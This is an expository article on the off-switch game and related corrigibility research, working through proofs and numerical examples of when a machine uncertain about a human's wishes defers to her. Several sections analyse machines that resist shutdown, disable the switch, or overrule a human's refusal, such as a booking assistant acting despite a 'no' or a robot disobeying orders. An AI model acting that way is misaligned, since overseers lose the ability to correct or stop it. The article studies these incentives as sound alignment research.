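# When toy game models of oversight mislead alignment conclusions

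## The off-switch game and what it proves

A toy model is a small formal model that isolates one mechanism and leaves out almost everything else. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, represents price wars and arms races with two players who have two choices each. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, use toy models to study oversight. In these models, a machine is about to do something, a person can allow it or stop it, and the question is whether the machine gains by leaving her that choice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; usually dated in later papers to 2017, when it appeared at a conference) introduced the best known of them. It proved that a machine that serves a person but is unsure what she wants can do no better than to propose its action and abide by her answer, provided she answers sensibly.

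Later work changed the game's assumptions one at a time, and the conclusion often changed as well. The reason is easier to see from the proof, which uses each assumption for a specific purpose.

### Why a machine might resist the switch

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard idealised rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because nearly any goal goes better if the agent keeps running to pursue it. Stuart Russell, one of the game's four authors, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that many AI researchers at the time did not recognise this point, and that the game was partly an attempt to make it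 with very simple mathematics.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already named the disposition that such an agent lacks. A corrigible agent accepts outside correction and does not work against it, which for them means at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
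3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new systems it builds.

Soares and colleagues then reduced the problem to a single button. Their agent maximises an ordinary utility function until somebody presses the button, and a separate shutdown utility afterwards. They proved that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that its programmers press the button. In the simplest case, a reward that exactly matches what the agent expects from carrying on removes both incentives, but leaves the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that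 such an agent may have no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. None of the versions that Soares and colleagues tried met all their requirements. They intended the button as a "small, formalized model" of a larger problem and did not plan to install it in real systems.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game takes a different approach based on reward learning, which means inferring what a person wants from their choices, orders, demonstrations or ratings. In the classic method, inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes behaviour and finds a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method to build helpers. A robot that adopts the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself.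 The method also assumes that the person behaves as if the robot weren't there, although a person training a robot would do better to teach it.

Their remedy was a game with a shared payoff, called the assistance game or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The reward R(s, aH, aR; θ) depends on the state of the world s, the actions of the human and the robot, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. The initial state and θ are drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. In every round, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward.

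In this set-up the human can have a reason to teach the robot, even though the rules don't require it. In one of the paper's examples, she can make two items in total, paperclips or staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.53, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. If she follows her preference and makes two paperclips, the robot concludes that she likes paperclips and makes 90 of them, which are worth 47.7 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot reads that as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.06 of immediate reward and gains 2.3 from what the robot makes.

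The off-switch game is a highly simplified assistance game, and researchers are still extending the broader framework. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to an environment with about 10^400 possible reward parameters, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version that repeats many times.

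### Three moves and one number

The off-switch game has one machine, one human and one candidate action, whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes the opening as a move by Nature, which picks U. The human sees U, but the machine has only a belief about it, which is a probability distribution over the values U might take.

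The machine then moves. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which by convention is worth 0. Or it can defer, meaning that it proposes the action, waits, and abides by her decision. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Machine's move | If the human says stop | If the human says go |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

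Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the game lets the machine decide whether the human has a say because nobody can measure an incentive to accept oversight if the machine in the model has no way to escape it. "Act at once" therefore covers every means of evasion, from cutting a wire to keeping the human away from the button. The game has no broken button to repair and no successor machine to build, so it is mainly relevant to the first item on Soares and colleagues' list.

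Let π(U) be the chance that the human allows the action when its value is U. Deferring is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, where E stands for the expectation under the machine's belief. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the better of those two is max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The machine does best to defer when Δ is positive. When Δ is negative, it does best to act if E[U] is above zero and to switch itself off if E[U] is below zero.

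### The proof

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Then π(U) is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, and the payoff from deferring is always the larger of U and 0:

E[π(U)U] = E[max(U, 0)]

For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging preserves these inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. It is therefore at least the greater of the two, so Δ ≥ 0.

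For the strict result, compare deferring with each alternative in turn. Compared with acting, deferring gains the harm that the human prevents, which comes to E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0). Compared with switching off, it gains the benefit that she lets through, E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0). Since Δ measures deferring against whichever alternative is better, it equals the smaller of these two gains:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

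If the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both quantities are above zero, and so is Δ. Deferring is then the single best move. Even a machine that is 99 per cent sure its action is good gains a little by asking, because asking loses nothing and a rational human catches the remaining one per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the size of Δ for normally distributed beliefs about U and found that it rises with the spread of the belief and falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. As the spread shrinks to zero, so does Δ. A machine that is certain of U is at best indifferent to the human's answer, and it prefers to decide without her if there is any chance that she will err.

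Both expectations in the formula are based on the machine's beliefs. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) makes this explicit in its restatement, where the machine is the only real decision-maker, the human is a probability rule inside the machine's calculation, and the analysis never uses the true value of U. The theorem concerns what a machine has reason to do given its beliefs. Whether the human then fares well depends on whether those beliefs are sound.

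### Alice's hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a numerical example of the off-switch game from Russell's 2019 book. Rob is an AI assistant that could book Alice into an expensive hotel, but it does not know how she feels about the price. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

The average of the range is 10, so booking outright is worth 10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If those are the only options, Rob books. But if Rob can also propose the booking and wait for Alice's decision, he does better. Three fifths of the range lies above zero, so Rob expects her to approve with probability 0.6, and the average value when she approves is 30. If she declines, the result is 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, more than the 10 from booking outright.

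The difference of 8 is Δ, and it matches the formula from the proof. Alice refuses with probability 0.4, and her refusals prevent an average harm of 20, so Δ = 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Rob's incentive to defer shrinks quickly as the same range shifts upward. If his belief runs from −20 to 80, booking outright is worth 30 and deferring is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32. Rob still defers, but the margin is 2 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees the sign of Δ but not its size, and when Δ is small, a small factor left out of the game could reverse Rob's choice.

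### The human as a coin flip

Suppose instead that Alice answers by flipping a weighted coin that comes up "yes" 60 per cent of the time. She approves as often as before, but her answer no longer depends on whether the booking is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Rob gets 10 by booking without asking, so Δ falls from 8 to −4.

If the human says go with a fixed probability p, whatever the value of U, deferring is worth p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0. This is a weighted average of E[U], the expected payoff from acting, and 0, the payoff from switching off. The machine could get either without deferring, so deferring can't beat the better of the two. It ties only when E[U] is zero or when the human always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff.

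What separates the two Alices is the covariance between her answer and U, that is, how far approval goes together with high value:

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The covariance is 0 for the coin, which makes deferring worth 6, and 12 for the rational Alice, which makes deferring worth 18. This covariance is the machine's only reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human who presses the switch with a bolt of lightning that happens to hit it. Both stop the machine, but only the human's press is evidence that the action was bad.

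This is also why uncertainty alone gives an agent no incentive to keep its off switch. An agent that is unsure of its reward function and can learn nothing more about it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function. It can only be indifferent to an off switch or opposed to it, which is roughly what Soares and colleagues had found. In the off-switch game, the human's answer gives the agent information about U. "The Off-Switch Game" compares its theorem to an older result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth discusses I. J. Good's 1967 version of that result.

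### What the authors claimed for it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, presenting it as a simplified model of situations with many people, many machines, deception and physical coercion. They expected its qualitative results to generalise, above all the idea that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions. They therefore advised designers that giving machines "an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer ...".

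Requiring the robot's uncertainty to be "appropriate" is a real restriction. "The Off-Switch Game" concludes that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. It models a designer who programs the robot to be less sure of the customer's wishes than the evidence warrants. This increases the robot's incentive to defer but reduces the value it delivers, and the loss grows more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

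"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that it leaves out a penalty for disabling the switch, more options for the machine, a human who is unsure what the machine plans, a second human, play over many rounds, and errors in the machine's model. It also highlights the limitation that the human's decision is the game's only source of information about U. If there were another source, a machine might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and only then decide whether to act.

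Soares and colleagues had doubted the general approach before the game existed. Their example is a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. The machine has every reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about which drug to use and not about whether its instructions are mistaken. The theorem does not answer this objection, because it assumes that U is what the human actually cares about and that her refusal is evidence about U. Both assumptions can be false for a machine with the wrong notion of value.

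Hadfield-Menell later called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and said that building present-day systems as solutions to such games would not on its own meaningfully reduce existential risk. But Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the off-switch result among the formal work that people use to argue that making dangerous agents shut down is easier than it looks.

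### The assumptions

Six features of the game carry the proof:

- The game lasts one round, so a machine that goes dark forfeits nothing except the action in hand. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, object that this hides the opportunity cost of shutdown, since a machine with a future would lose the chance to go on observing, learning and acting.
- Asking is free. An approved action is worth exactly what it would have been worth without the question, as if delay and human attention cost nothing.
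- The human is rational and informed. She knows U and acts on it without error. These are separate demands, since a person can reason perfectly from incomplete facts.
- The machine's prior is correct. Strictly, Δ ≥ 0 holds for any belief, but a belief that rules out U < 0 brings Δ down to exactly zero. The machine then sees no loss in skipping the question, even if the action is in fact a disaster. The machine must also be right about how the human decides.
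- The payoff is shared: whatever the human gets, the machine gets. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the point that getting a machine to optimise a human's utility in the first place is a difficult open problem.
- There is one machine, so that waiting never hands an advantage to a rival.

Neth adds the assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility and that it is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. They are easy to miss because almost every model in this literature shares them.

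### Three kinds of reversal

Changing an assumption can reverse the conclusion in three ways, and papers that report "the machine no longer defers" do not always specify which one applies.

When Δ falls below zero, the machine stops deferring. This need not hurt anyone. The original paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with exact numbers in which the human is perfectly rational but still does better when the machine defers less. She knows which operating system her computer runs, and the machine knows which system a piece of code is for. The pair earn 1 on average if the machine always asks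 before running the code, and 7/4 if it runs one kind of code without asking and asks about the other.

In a reversal of welfare, the human ends up worse off than the model predicted. This can accompany a reversal of behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where a sign error in the reward function leads the machine to ignore a shutdown order, which harms her badly. Welfare can also reverse while the machine obeys perfectly. Carey and Everitt define obedience and benefit separately. A machine is obedient if it is certain to shut down when asked, and beneficial if the human's expected utility is not negative. To conclude that an obedient machine is beneficial, they also require that the human ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for her, and that shutting down itself do no harm on average. Conversely, they describe a chatbot that manipulates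 its user and then does the reverse of what she asks, yet still shuts down whenever it should.

Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the human more, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less, even though both seem like obvious ways to make it defer more. The advice to a designer can also reverse when the machine's behaviour doesn't change. In the original game, adding uncertainty past a certain point makes the machine worse at its job without changing how much it defers.

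A reversal of behaviour can still be harmful. The toddler's car and the code-running machine do better on payoffs that the modeller specified and the machine knows correctly, but people want an off switch largely for cases where the machine is wrong about the payoffs.

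## When the human errs or the machine distrusts the answer

The proof that Δ is never negative assumes a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this assumption did not hold in many situations and relaxed it in the same paper. Their toddler in the self-driving car is an extreme case. They say the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. Most overseers fall between the toddler and the perfectly rational Alice, so it matters how much error a machine will tolerate before it stops asking.

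### Mistakes about small stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error as noisy rationality, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The chance that the human approves an action worth U is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β has the same units as U and determines how often she misjudges an action of a given value. If an action is worth exactly β to her, she wrongly stops it 27 per cent of the time. If it is worth 3β, she stops it about 5 per cent of the time, and at 5β less than 1 per cent. She becomes perfectly rational as β shrinks to zero, and her chance of stopping any given action approaches 50 per cent as β grows.

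Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of her approval curve, and C is the event that she overrides the machine's best guess, either by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if she overrode it just as often but her overrides were unrelated to U. The first term is the covariance between her answer and U, in the form it takes when the machine's belief about U is normal. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how steeply her approval rises as actions improve. An overseer who says no to nearly everything has an almost flat curve, so the machine has little reason to ask her.

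The original paper plotted the boundary at which Δ reaches zero. Agrawal and colleagues found an exact formula for it. Deferring is at least as good as the machine's other two moves if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

The proof is short. Take μ above zero, so that the machine's best alternative is to act. Deferring then differs from acting only when the human stops the action, which gives Δ = −E[U × (1 − π(U))]. The chance that she stops it can be written as

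1 − π(U) = e^(−U/2β) / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β))

Multiplying the machine's bell curve by the numerator gives another bell curve of the same width, scaled by a positive constant, with its centre moved down from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). The remaining factor, U / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)), takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average over the new curve has the same sign as the new centre and is zero when the centre is zero. Because of the minus sign in front, Δ is negative when μ exceeds σ²/(2β). For negative μ everything is mirrored, except that a machine that doesn't defer switches itself off instead of acting.

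With μ = 10 and σ = 10, the condition is 10 ≤ 100/(2β), so the machine defers as long as β is at most 5. At β = 5, the human stops an action worth 10 to her about 12 per cent of the time. Averaged over the machine's beliefs about the action's value, she gives the wrong answer in about 16 per cent of cases. The machine accepts this much error because most of her mistakes concern actions that hardly matter either way.

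The tolerance for human error drops quickly as the machine becomes more certain. The largest acceptable β is proportional to σ², so halving σ from 10 to 5 cuts it from 5 to 1.25. A machine with μ = 0 defers however noisy the human is, because it has no initial preference for her to overrule.

### Mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals

Wängberg and colleagues objected that normal beliefs and this particular error curve are often unnatural assumptions, and that game theory deals with rational players, which a noisily rational human is not. They therefore modelled the human as a rational player with random goals. Chance determines U, and then whether the human maximises her true utility or its negative. Someone who answers correctly with probability p behaves like someone who has the right goals with probability p and the opposite goals otherwise. If she has the right goals, the two players'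 interests coincide; if she has the opposite goals, they are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The machine can't tell which game it is in.

In this version the machine can have any belief about U, and the human can be more reliable about good actions than about bad ones. The machine's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.) Deferring beats acting when

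Pr(bad) × Pr(she stops a bad action) × average harm > Pr(good) × Pr(she stops a good action) × average benefit

The left side is the harm that her correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost to her mistaken refusals. Mistaken approvals only reduce the left side. An overcautious overseer is therefore a greater risk than a lax one to a machine that is inclined to act. If she never stops a good action, the machine gains by asking her even if she approves most of the bad ones.

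These five numbers are sufficient only for some patterns of human error, though Wängberg and colleagues present them as sufficient for any. The formula multiplies how often the human errs by the average stake, so it is exact only if, among good actions and among bad ones, she errs as often when the stake is large as when it is small. This condition fails for a noisily rational human, who errs less often when more is at stake.

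Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to model an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and note that the machine in that model never learns her preferences. In their game, the human first sends the machine comparisons between options, with random noise in her judgement. The machine uses these to estimate her utility, then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. As in the original game, deferring to a noisy human is never the machine's best choice when it is certain of her utility, and uncertainty makes deference possible but doesn't guarantee it.

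They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Three other versions estimated their uncertainty with differing accuracy but made similar decisions, so having some estimate of uncertainty mattered much more for deferring than having a precise one.

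Some apparent human error may come from the way the machine asks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between two options she cannot compare. She may pick at random, and pick differently the next time. A machine that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as noise and trust her less, although she has made no mistake. They conclude that the machine's model should allow for options she can't rank.

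### One misleading answer in eighty

Neth considers a different kind of error, one that is equally likely whether the stakes are high or low. Rob, the assistant from the hotel example, is now more optimistic and thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking her has an expected value of 40. Alice gives a misleading answer with probability ε, refusing a hotel she would like or approving one she would dislike.

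| Alice's true preference | Probability | Average value of booking | Chance that she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would like the hotel | 0.9 | 45 | 1 − ε |
| She would dislike it | 0.1 | −5 | ε |

A refusal is worth 0, so the value of deferring is

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Deferring beats booking by only 0.5 even when the answers are perfect. It loses that advantage once the rate of misleading answers, ε, exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

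Rob may expect misleading answers for several reasons. A noisy line could turn a "yes" into a "no". Alice could be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth thinks a noisy line may be fixable but self-deception is much harder to deal with. He also doesn't think designers can simply make Rob ignore the possibility of deception. A machine that gave no weight to human deceit would do badly at tasks that depend on understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so people probably wouldn't deploy it for anything important.

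The limit of 1.2 per cent is specific to this belief. Write G for the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and H for the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, each weighted by its probability. If the machine leans towards acting, it defers as long as

ε ≤ H / (G + H)

In the optimistic case, G is 40.5 and H is 0.5. In the original hotel example, with values from −40 to 60, G is 18 and H is 8, so Rob would keep deferring until almost 31 per cent of Alice's answers were misleading. If Rob is 99 per cent sure that she will like the hotel, with values from −1 to 99, he would stop deferring if about one answer in 10,000 were misleading. Neth makes the general point that, for any error rate above zero, a machine can be confident enough to stop deferring.

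The original guarantee, which covered every possible belief, therefore holds only when the chance of a misleading answer is exactly zero. For a particular belief, though, the machine can still defer despite a good deal of error. Which result matters more depends on whether a designer needs a proof that covers every case or good behaviour in a typical one.

The type of error also makes a large difference. Suppose Rob keeps the belief from −10 to 90, but Alice is noisily rational and gives no misleading answers of Neth's kind. Rob then defers until β reaches about 6.6, at which point she is wrong about 8 per cent of the time, more than six times the error rate he tolerates when her mistakes are random. Noisy rationality is a fair description of someone who has trouble choosing between two similar hotels, but it poorly describes garbled messages and lies because they can be just as likely when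 the stakes are high. Estimates of how often people err are therefore of limited use here unless they also show which decisions people get wrong.

### Listening is different from obeying

If 2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring is worth 39.68, so Rob does better by booking. A fourth option would let Rob ask for Alice's answer and then make its own decision.

If Alice refuses, Rob puts the probability that she would dislike the hotel at about 84 per cent. But she would dislike it by only 5 on average, and if the refusal is misleading she would like it by 45 on average. Booking after a refusal is still worth about 2.8 to Rob, so it books whether she refuses or approves. Because her answer can't change what Rob does, the value of asking is exactly 40, the same as booking without asking.

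Deferring is worth less than this because a machine that defers can no longer hear a refusal and go ahead anyway. It does best to defer only if it would follow either answer of its own accord, which requires that a refusal make the action look bad on balance and that an approval make it look good. Both conditions always hold when the human is perfectly reliable, so learning from her and obeying her are equivalent. Neth shows that this equivalence fails as soon as her answers can mislead.

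### Good's theorem

Good's theorem, the result on free information to which the original paper compared its own, concerns an agent that can either choose an action now or first look at some evidence at no cost. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson that later writers neglected, and Frank Ramsey had set it out in an unpublished note. In symbols, with f for an available action and e for a piece of evidence that might turn up,

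Σ Pr(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f]

where the sum runs over all the possible pieces of evidence and each maximum is over the available actions. The right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is the value of waiting, finding out which e is true and then taking whichever action looks best.

The inequality holds because the action that looks best now will still be available later. An agent could ignore the evidence and do as well as before, so if it changes its plan only when the evidence makes another action look better, it can't expect to do worse.

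Good's theorem is about expected value, so true evidence can still leave someone worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of a person who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. At first she prefers to stay in. She then learns, correctly, that it is not raining, and goes out expecting 10. It is windy, so she gets 6 instead of 8. The theorem allows such cases because the agent expects the gains from helpful evidence to be at least as large as these losses.

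Pettigrew lists the conditions. The evidence must be free and true, and exactly one possible piece of evidence must hold in each state of the world. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that its new probability for any claim equals its old probability for that claim given the evidence.

Noise in the human's answer doesn't violate these conditions, since Rob can treat "it sounds as if Alice said no" as the evidence. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, provided the agent updates suitably. Misleading answers therefore give Rob no reason to avoid hearing from Alice, although they can give it a reason not to obey her.

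### When a machine would rather not know

Neth's other argument challenges the theorem's conditions, one of which is expected-utility maximisation. Some decision theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and designers might want this in a cautious machine. Such an agent will sometimes refuse to look at evidence because it gives extra weight to the risk of being misled. A similar problem affects agents that use a range of probabilities when they lack the information to settle on one. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for these agents under the plausible decision theories available. A referee suggested to Neth that designers could avoid building machines of these kinds. He replied that this would have a real drawback, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their assistants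 to share that attitude.

The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize. It is not enough that it always does. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with Ann, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can decline to bet, or bet on the second toss and win $1 if right or lose $2 if wrong. Before betting, she may look at the first toss for free.

The first toss has no bearing on the second, so Ann should decline the bet either way. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that looking would lead her into the gambler's fallacy. Seeing heads would then make her 90 per cent confident of tails next, and seeing tails would make her 90 per cent confident of heads. In that state she would take the bet, which on her current beliefs has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 to her, and refusing to look is worth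 0. Ann maximises expected utility, so she is right to refuse the information, even if she never commits the fallacy.

This result can also hold when the first toss is useful to Ann. In a variant, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is evidence about the bias, and she can choose between moderate and very risky bets. She still does better not to look if she puts her chance of overreacting to the evidence above 1/7.

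Neth argues that advanced machines will have reason to be in Ann's position. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it. They are also physical objects that can malfunction, and a capable one would presumably know this. If there is any probability, however small, that an agent will fail to conditionalize, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

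This argument is weaker than the one from misleading answers. It shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common or lead to large losses, and Ann's expected loss shrinks in proportion to ε. It also applies to a different version of the game. If Alice's answer takes effect automatically, Rob doesn't need to update on anything, so doubts about its own reasoning give it no reason to avoid asking her. Those doubts matter only if Rob hears the answer and then decides for itself. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that misleading answers can end deference when Alice's decision is binding, and that aversion to information can end it when her decision is not. The off-switch game could leave the version unspecified because, under its assumptions, the machine behaves the same way in both.

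### Should the machine overrule her?

A referee objected to Neth that a machine serving Alice's interests should ignore her answer if it is probably a mistake, or if obeying it would harm her far more than ignoring it. For example, the car should not stop on a motorway because a toddler pressed a button. On this view, a robot with a good model of a person can serve her better than one that does whatever she says.

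Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally by its own standards, and that its conduct also looks fine from outside if its prior, its belief before Alice answers, is reasonable. With a strange prior, the same reasoning can produce terrible decisions. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what people want. That would be less dangerous if the machine always deferred, because the human could stop it whenever it had the wrong idea. But if deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right, and Neth sees no reason to think that this is any easier than getting the reward function right.

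The hotel example supports his point. Suppose two copies of Rob face the same Alice, who gives a misleading answer 2 per cent of the time. The copy that believes the hotel's value lies between −40 and 60 expects to gain 7.48 by deferring to her. The copy that believes it lies between −10 and 90 expects to lose 0.32 by deferring, so it books without asking her. If the hotel is in fact worth −10 to Alice, which both copies consider possible, she stops the first copy 98 per cent of the time but never gets the chance to stop the second. She is equally reliable in both cases, but she loses control of the second copy because it is more confident that it should book, and she may have wanted an off switch precisely because that confidence could be misplaced.

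The machine also needs an estimate of how reliable she is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the premise that human answers are informative as "an engineering commitment", because behaviour alone does not reveal both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. A designer who sets β or ε too high gives the machine grounds to dismiss sound objections. Setting either too low makes the machine more obedient but gives it an inaccurate picture of human psychology, which Neth thinks would make the machine useless for other work.

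It is unclear how often a real machine would face such a choice. Neth expects the probability of non-deference to be substantial because people so often misreport what they want, but he gives no measured rate, and in the original hotel example Rob tolerates many misleading answers. His other reason for concern is stronger. In an example he borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and has some doubt about the answers it would get, it may go ahead without asking. A single failure of that kind would be irreversible, so it is little comfort that the machine defers almost all the time.

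## When the machine's model of the reward is wrong

Neth objected that a machine's deference depends on its prior. In the hotel examples, the possible errors in that prior were fairly mild, because Rob knew what could make a hotel good or bad for Alice and was unsure only how much she would like this one. A designer has to supply that background knowledge and can get it wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied robots whose model omits things the human cares about. Carey studied machines whose reward function contains a sign error. Both kinds of machine are uncertain about what the human wants, as the off-switch theorem requires, but can still harm her by ignoring her orders.

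### What a robot gains by disobeying

In Milli and colleagues' game, the human orders an action in every round, and the robot receives the order before deciding what to do. Both get the same reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features. If the action is booking a hotel, the features might be price, noise and distance from the station. The parameter θ lists the human's weight for each feature. Only she knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from her orders. She is noisily rational, so she sometimes orders the wrong action.

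The paper tracks two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what she ordered. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward that she gets from the robot's judgement:

autonomy advantage = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot's advantage is never negative if its model is correct. This robot computes the average value of θ given all the orders so far, and takes the action that scores highest under that average. It disobeys only when it expects to do better than by following the order, and a correct model makes those expectations right on average. It obeys every order only if the human never errs.

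As the human gives more orders, the robot learns θ and eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. In the long run, the robot gains more from a human who errs often, because it has more errors to correct, but it also learns more slowly from her.

### Why a cruder estimate can be safer

Averaging over every possible θ takes a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues also studied a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single θ that makes the human's orders most probable. This robot ignores its prior, which makes it safer.

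A wrong value of β, the parameter for how noisy the human's choices are, doesn't change the robot's behavior. Under noisy rationality, the probability of an order depends only on the ratio θ/β, where θ is the vector of reward weights. If the designer sets β twice too high, the robot's estimate of θ also doubles, but doubling every weight doesn't change how the robot ranks its actions.

The "optimal" robot lacks this protection, because β determines how much weight it gives an order relative to its prior. Suppose Rob is 80 per cent sure that Alice prefers hotel A to hotel B by one unit, and gives a 20 per cent chance to the reverse. Alice then orders B. With β = 0.5 in his model, Rob expects her to name the better hotel 88 per cent of the time, so his probability that she prefers B rises to 65 per cent and he obeys. With β = 2, he expects her to be right only 62 per cent of the time, so the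 probability rises to just 29 per cent and he books A. A maximum-likelihood robot would book B in both cases.

This tolerance is narrow because her choices still have to be noisily rational, even if the designer is wrong about how noisy they are.

The maximum-likelihood robot follows the human's first order as long as some value of θ would make that order the best choice. The optimal robot may reject the same order because of its prior.

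A robot that acts on an estimate of θ can't follow an order to take a "dominated" action, meaning one that isn't the single best choice under any θ. Suppose three actions have two features each, with scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two weights in θ add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less. The middle action is never the single best choice, so the robot won't take it even if the human has a good reason for ordering it.

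### Missing features and surplus features

Milli and colleagues tested wrong models in simulations with 10 actions, 10 relevant features and β = 2. They drew the weights and the features from normal distributions, then gave the maximum-likelihood robot either too few features or too many.

When its reward model had surplus features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right model. It still reached the largest possible autonomy advantage, because the evidence eventually drives the irrelevant weights towards zero. When the model was missing features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could easily become negative (the paper's term is "rebellion regret"). The human would then have been better off with a robot that obeyed blindly.

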